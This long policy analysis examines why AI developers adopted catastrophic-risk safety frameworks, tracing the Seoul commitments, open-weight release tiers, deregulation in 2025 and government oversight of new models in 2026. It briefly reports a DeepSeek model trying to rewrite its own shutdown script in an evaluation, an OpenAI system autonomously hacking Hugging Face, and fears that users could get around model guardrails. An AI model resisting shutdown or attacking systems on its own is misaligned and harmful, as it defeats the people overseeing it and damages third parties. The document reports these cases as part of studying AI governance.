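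DeepSeek had no known history of worrying about extinction. By January 2025 it had released an open model that competed with OpenAI's o1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but its catastrophic-risk policy came almost two years later. Its case and Meta's suggest that having strong models wasn't enough to make a company adopt a policy early. Two companies are too few to settle the question, especially as DeepSeek works under a different government and different rules.

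### The Seoul commitments

Catastrophic-risk policies reached companies with few safety-focused founders mainly through a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, among them the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later.

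Each company promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. It also had to publish a framework containing all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the summit, so the approaching event may have led the company to publish sooner. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the month of the Paris deadline. The deadline explains that timing much better than the risk itself does, since it is very unlikely that all four companies' models became dangerous,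 or their executives became frightened, in the same month.

The commitments did not specify which dangers a framework had to cover. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave examples in a separate statement at the summit, including help with chemical or biological weapons and AI's ability to evade human oversight, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Most companies chose much the same list as the three early adopters, but Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Nvidia's covers weapons and cyberattacks but also large-scale unlawful discrimination.

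Cohere's and Nvidia's policies show that a company could apply the format to present harms. They also weaken the idea that the format was designed to distract from discrimination, since it could easily cover discrimination. However, both policies were less restrictive than most, and METR found no capability thresholds in either.

Not every company that signed went on to publish a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had produced no framework: Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written about AI that runs on its devices. The other 12 of the 20 signatories had a frontier safety policy, which is a decent result for a promise without penalties.

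### Why organisations copy one another

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They argued that early adopters of a new practice often want to solve a problem. Once enough organisations have adopted it, others follow because it makes them look legitimate, whether or not it helps them.

A study of American cities by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker, published the same year, illustrates the difference. Between 1880 and 1935, many cities began to hire officials by examination instead of political patronage. A city's own circumstances, such as the size of its immigrant population, helped predict whether it would adopt the reform early. They did little to predict late adoption, because by then any properly run city was expected to use examinations.

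DiMaggio and Powell described three reasons organisations copy each other in this way: pressure from governments and other powerful organisations, uncertainty about what to do, and staff who share a profession. All three appear in the spread of frontier safety policies.

The most visible reason for later adoption was government pressure. The Seoul deadline was voluntary, but a company that ignored it risked embarrassment in front of the governments that might soon regulate it. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 later brought the custom closer to a duty by calling for defined risk thresholds. The later adopters' motives were therefore partly about regulators, as both regulatory explanations say, but these companies were mostly meeting a government's request, which is very different from trying to distract it.

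Organisations facing a problem nobody understands well copy others, usually a competitor that seems successful. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, graded AI help with CBRN weapons on nearly the same four-step scale that OpenAI had published 14 months earlier. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Companies that had worked out the dangers independently would probably have produced more varied policies.

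Professional ties spread ideas more slowly. People who trained in the same places or move between the same employers tend to bring the same ideas about good practice with them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business in March 2024, almost a year before Microsoft published its framework. METR, which had advised Anthropic on the first policy, later catalogued the others and wrote example drafts for more companies to adapt.

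DeepSeek's policy shows the same kind of ties in China. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it refers to red lines in a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation whose stated aim is "a long and flourishing future". A week earlier, Concordia had published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto. DeepSeek has no known founder who feared runaway AI, yet the evaluation it paid for included a test for an early sign of it. In that test, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

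Researchers who feared a catastrophe designed the format of these policies, and companies that did not share their fear adopted it for more ordinary reasons. Belief in catastrophic risk may therefore explain how the policies originated but reveal little about why most companies have one.

### Developers of open-weight models

Strict rules on biological weapons are hardest on companies that publish their model weights, because a bad test result may force them to withhold the weights that attract customers and researchers. If these companies followed only their commercial interests, they would have no such rules.

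Several companies have catastrophic-risk policies, but they measure danger differently. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Neither standard becomes looser when a competitor releases a dangerous model. The test in Meta's framework is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so the result depends on what else an attacker could use.

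DeepSeek went further and based its policy on comparisons with other models. In each risk area, a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model goes into tier L1, and DeepSeek may publish its weights after ordinary safety checks. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model is L2 and needs further analysis, safeguards and approval from an ethics committee. A model that reaches the level of the best closed models is L3, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only with written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the company's red lines.

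Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of how much models help with pathogens, and the best closed model scores 80. These scores are invented, since DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. A new DeepSeek model that scored 70 would be L2. If another company then published weights for a model that scored 75, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, even though it would be as useful to a terrorist as before.

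There is a reasonable argument for this, since holding back the weaker model achieves little when anyone can download the stronger one. But it also means the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone else, and it suits a company that wants to keep publishing weights. Anderson-Samways and colleagues found a similar problem with shifting baselines in the early policies.

The policy still includes limits that could hurt DeepSeek's business. Approval to offer a model online doesn't cover releasing its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must test candidates for open release without the safeguards it adds to its online service, which is the right test for a model anyone can download.

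Other Chinese companies have taken precautions with particular models. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. In October Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

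These decisions are some of the best evidence for the capability explanation. Neither company is known for founders who feared extinction, and each restricted a model once hacking had become a practical problem. They acted about three years after Anthropic's first policy, a rough indication of how long a developer without worried founders might have waited.

Government pressure may have contributed, though. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or discover vulnerabilities. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China may also introduce graded rules for open weights, in which case DeepSeek's three tiers could be an attempt to get ahead of them.

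Chinese developers still rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021 and found published results for only 31, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and because the count goes back to 2021, it includes many models too weak to need a weapons test.

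## Why did the safeguards outlast the deregulation of 2025?

The safeguards lasted mainly because the models kept improving, and because the officials who were dismantling AI regulation had few objections to safeguards against weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections against biological misuse during 2025, after the threat of federal rules had faded. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

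The change of government is the closest thing we have to an experiment on the companies' motives. If they had adopted CBRN safeguards mainly because they expected federal rules, they should have relaxed them once those rules became unlikely. Federal rules remained unlikely for about 15 months, from Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and officials began to change their minds. The companies' behavior after that is much weaker evidence, because they again faced the threat of federal rules.

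### What Washington dropped and what it kept

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which effectively ended the federal testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested, in line with the barrier explanation, that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. A company that had written its safety policy to please the White House now had a reason to keep quiet about it.

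In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests new models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The policy released in July was more supportive of safety testing than the speeches had been. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has one section on evaluating frontier models for national-security risks and another on investing in biosecurity. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed its warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". CAISI was to lead the evaluations, working with the developers and with agencies with expertise in biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that a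 national-security memorandum signed by Biden had contained a similar provision. The plan also backed screening orders for synthetic DNA to catch customers trying to buy the parts of a dangerous virus.

Efforts to address present harms fared worse. In the same plan, the White House asked the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

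The administration lost interest in bias but not in biological weapons, so a company that cared only about pleasing the administration would have kept its CBRN safeguards anyway. This makes it much harder to infer developers' motives from how they responded to deregulation. The theory that they emphasized catastrophic hazards to divert regulators from present harms is somewhat weaker, because federal officials were no longer threatening rules on discrimination and developers had less reason to divert them. But lawsuits and state laws on present harms continued.

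### What the companies did in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed the biological threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a CBRN weapon. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

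Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Opus 4, though it said it had not determined whether the model needed them. According to a news report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the fear behind the decision was that someone might try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the ordinary ASL-2 rules, as it explained in its report on the two models.

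The safeguards restrict a narrow range of uses. Programs called classifiers check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block serious help with chemical or biological weapons. Other measures protect the model weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so copying out a file as large as a frontier model would take a long time and probably attract attention.

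In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director who joined Anthropic in January 2025, described the burden this put on the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that run Claude and keep them reliable and inexpensive to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that cloud companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters. Anthropic reported in a research paper that an early version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. That is a real burden for a company short of computing power, although later versions may have needed less.

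Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something much like the scaling policy. He was less sure that the result was worth the effort. He also worried that the focus on stolen weights had led the company to neglect duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. His account makes it hard to dismiss the safeguards as being just for show. It also suggests that a rule from 2023 still affected how the company spent money in 2025, whatever the reasons for writing it.

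OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "high" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. In its safety report, OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added automated monitoring of conversations about biology and suspended accounts whose users seemed to be seeking dangerous help. It treated the more powerful version of GPT-5 the same way in August.

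Two competitors strengthened their biological safeguards within two months of each other, before either had proof of danger and while the federal government was promising deregulation. This is the best evidence from the period against the idea that developers kept their safeguards because they feared federal regulation.

The other companies' records are less consistent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report, but in August it added precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model was nearing the company's warning level for CBRN weapons. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report, then published one in August that described filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Meta, which had championed open weights, released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April, but in July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote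 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Google and xAI were thus adding filters while neglecting their published reports. A company that wanted to impress officials would work on those reports first, so their lateness is consistent with fewer officials looking. It doesn't show that the companies' protection against weapons got worse.

### The promise that did not survive

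OpenAI loosened its rules before Anthropic did. In April 2025, three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Anthropic made a smaller retreat that May when, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky later wrote that some employees had believed the standard required protection against such insiders, which he thought unrealistic in the time available.

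The larger retreat came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. The table compares version 3.0 with the version under which Anthropic released Opus 4.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help people with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon | Anthropic must have ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" those safeguards |
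| A model could help expert teams make a far more destructive weapon | Anthropic expects to require stronger, ASL-4 safeguards | Anthropic will apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry |
| The safeguards are not ready | Anthropic must not train or deploy the model unless it can make the risk acceptable some other way | Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to stop |
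| Keeping the public informed | Anthropic publishes the main findings of its assessments | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic gave a collective-action problem as its reason. If one careful company paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would be unable to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet. It offered to follow the stricter recommendations if it was confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same.

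Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave more practical reasons. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The company would then have had to protect its model weights against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Admitting that a model had reached a threshold would have badly hurt the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

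Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still could not show whether the biological risk was high or low. He expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thought that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

His argument about distorted testing is a good one, because staff who know that one answer will shut down the business may find reasons to give the other. But the same reasoning would excuse a company from almost any rule expensive enough to matter, and here the people best placed to judge whether a pause is worthwhile work for the company that would have to pause. Letting outside testers make the decision would also remove the pressure, and Anthropic's own document says that third-party governance would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations.

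Karnofsky denied that the new policy was a response to learning that strong regulation was unlikely, which he said was not very recent news. He presented the policy mainly as a fix for design flaws. However, he had been pushing for it for about a year, since the early months of the Trump administration. He also wrote that more ambitious rules might have made sense if politicians had been willing to slow AI down as they had slowed nuclear power. So the political climate was at least part of the background.

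The retreat gives the regulatory explanations some support. A promise to halt training impresses lawmakers and demands little while the danger is distant, and Anthropic withdrew it when few people in Washington were asking for it and the danger was getting closer. Yet the company kept its classifiers, which were already costing it money and annoying its customers. A company interested only in appearances would more likely have kept the promise and skimped on the classifiers. Competition explains the pattern better, because Anthropic could keep up with OpenAI while paying for classifiers but not while halting training for two years.

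Anthropic did not persuade some of its likely sympathisers. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". According to the news site The Next Web, they accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

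Dario Amodei had signed the same organisation's 2023 statement on extinction. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably had quite different complaints. We can't tell from their number whether Claude's safeguards got weaker. But the statement shows that sharing the Anthropic founders' fear of catastrophe no longer meant trusting the company to act on it.

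### Washington changes its mind

Mythos Preview's skill at hacking pushed the administration toward overseeing new models, which years of warnings about extinction had not done. Within weeks of the announcement, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer, and officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give CAISI early access to their new models. Meanwhile, the administration was trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

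On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary process with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
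3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order ruled out compulsory licensing. It also did not address biology, since only a model's cyber abilities determine whether the order covers it. Anthropic's February policy had not set a threshold for cyberattacks. The company's most costly restriction on a model and the government's sharpest policy change therefore both concerned a danger that the company's main safety policy did not formally cover.

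Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration restricted two newer Anthropic models without a licensing law. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Officials feared that users could get around the models' guardrails, Fortune (2026) reported. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

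Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not want government control over early access to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news". OpenAI got permission for a broad launch in July.

Altman's reaction is some evidence against the barrier explanation, since an executive whom the rules protected from competitors would probably want to keep them. In 2023 he had asked the Senate for an agency that could license powerful models. Three years later he had something like a licence, and OpenAI could afford the paperwork, but he wanted to be rid of it. He may have objected only to the improvised way in which officials were deciding, which Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called an "opaque, almost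 vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. One drawback for users was that Fable 5 would now redirect some routine coding and debugging to an older model, Opus 4.8, as RANE noted. These safeguards can't count as evidence that Anthropic protects the public out of conviction, because the government had taken its best products off the market until the company added them.

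In August the administration finished the framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. A source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The article also stated that nothing in the framework restricted open models after their release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which is left-leaning and critical of Trump, acknowledged that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. By mid-October the framework was still secret, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*.

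Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, outside audits, and a committee of independent directors to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

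The immediate cause was a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, by an OpenAI system acting on its own. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. If so, the company's safeguards against the more pressing danger of 2026 had not kept up with its models, while its biological safeguards stayed in place.

In December the six companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges were still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The administration had mocked its predecessor's safety rules, but its use of export controls had led it to voluntary commitments much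 like those of July 2023.

### How much the 15 months can prove

In a proper experiment, the threat of regulation would have vanished and everything else would have stayed the same. Neither happened.

There was less regulation to remove than the speeches implied. By the Center for American Progress's count, Biden's order had imposed only two main kinds of rules on AI and cloud companies. The voluntary commitments of 2023 were separate from the order, and the White House said the companies intended them to last until formal rules on the same issues came into force. Anthropic was still citing them as a reason for its policy in May 2025. EU obligations for the most capable models took effect that August, and California passed SB 53 in September. Whoever was president, any company that wanted customers in both places had to keep managing catastrophic risks.

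Companies could also expect the politics to change again. A government can issue an executive order faster than a company can build a security team, so a developer that dismantled its safeguards in 2025 would have had to rebuild them in a hurry in 2026. A company that cared only about regulation might therefore have kept them as insurance.

Anthropic had also spent much of the money before the deregulation. It published its research on the classifiers less than two weeks after Trump's inauguration, so most of that work dates from the Biden years. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards when its newest model did not yet need them. Keeping a filter is much cheaper than building one. The running costs that Karnofsky described were real, but paying them is weaker evidence of conviction than paying the full cost would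 have been.

The biggest complication is that the models kept getting more capable. The test results of early 2025 might have led even a company unconcerned about extinction to add the same filters, so the filters' survival is almost no help in determining whether companies kept them because of beliefs about extinction or because of what the models could do.

Commercial caution would also have favored keeping the safeguards, because the companies still had customers and reputations to protect, and deregulation in Washington did not remove the risk of lawsuits. Anthropic told potential investors in September 2026 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report cited by Duball, and the Hugging Face hack had already led to a class action against OpenAI.

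The invented figures used earlier had nine in ten fearful companies and three in ten regulation-minded ones keeping their safeguards, which favoured fear by three to one. These complications raise the second figure. With European and state rules in force, security agencies still interested and another election coming, perhaps six in ten regulation-minded companies would also have kept their safeguards. The evidence then favours fear by only three to two, which would move someone who began at even odds to 60% confidence in that explanation, instead of 75%.
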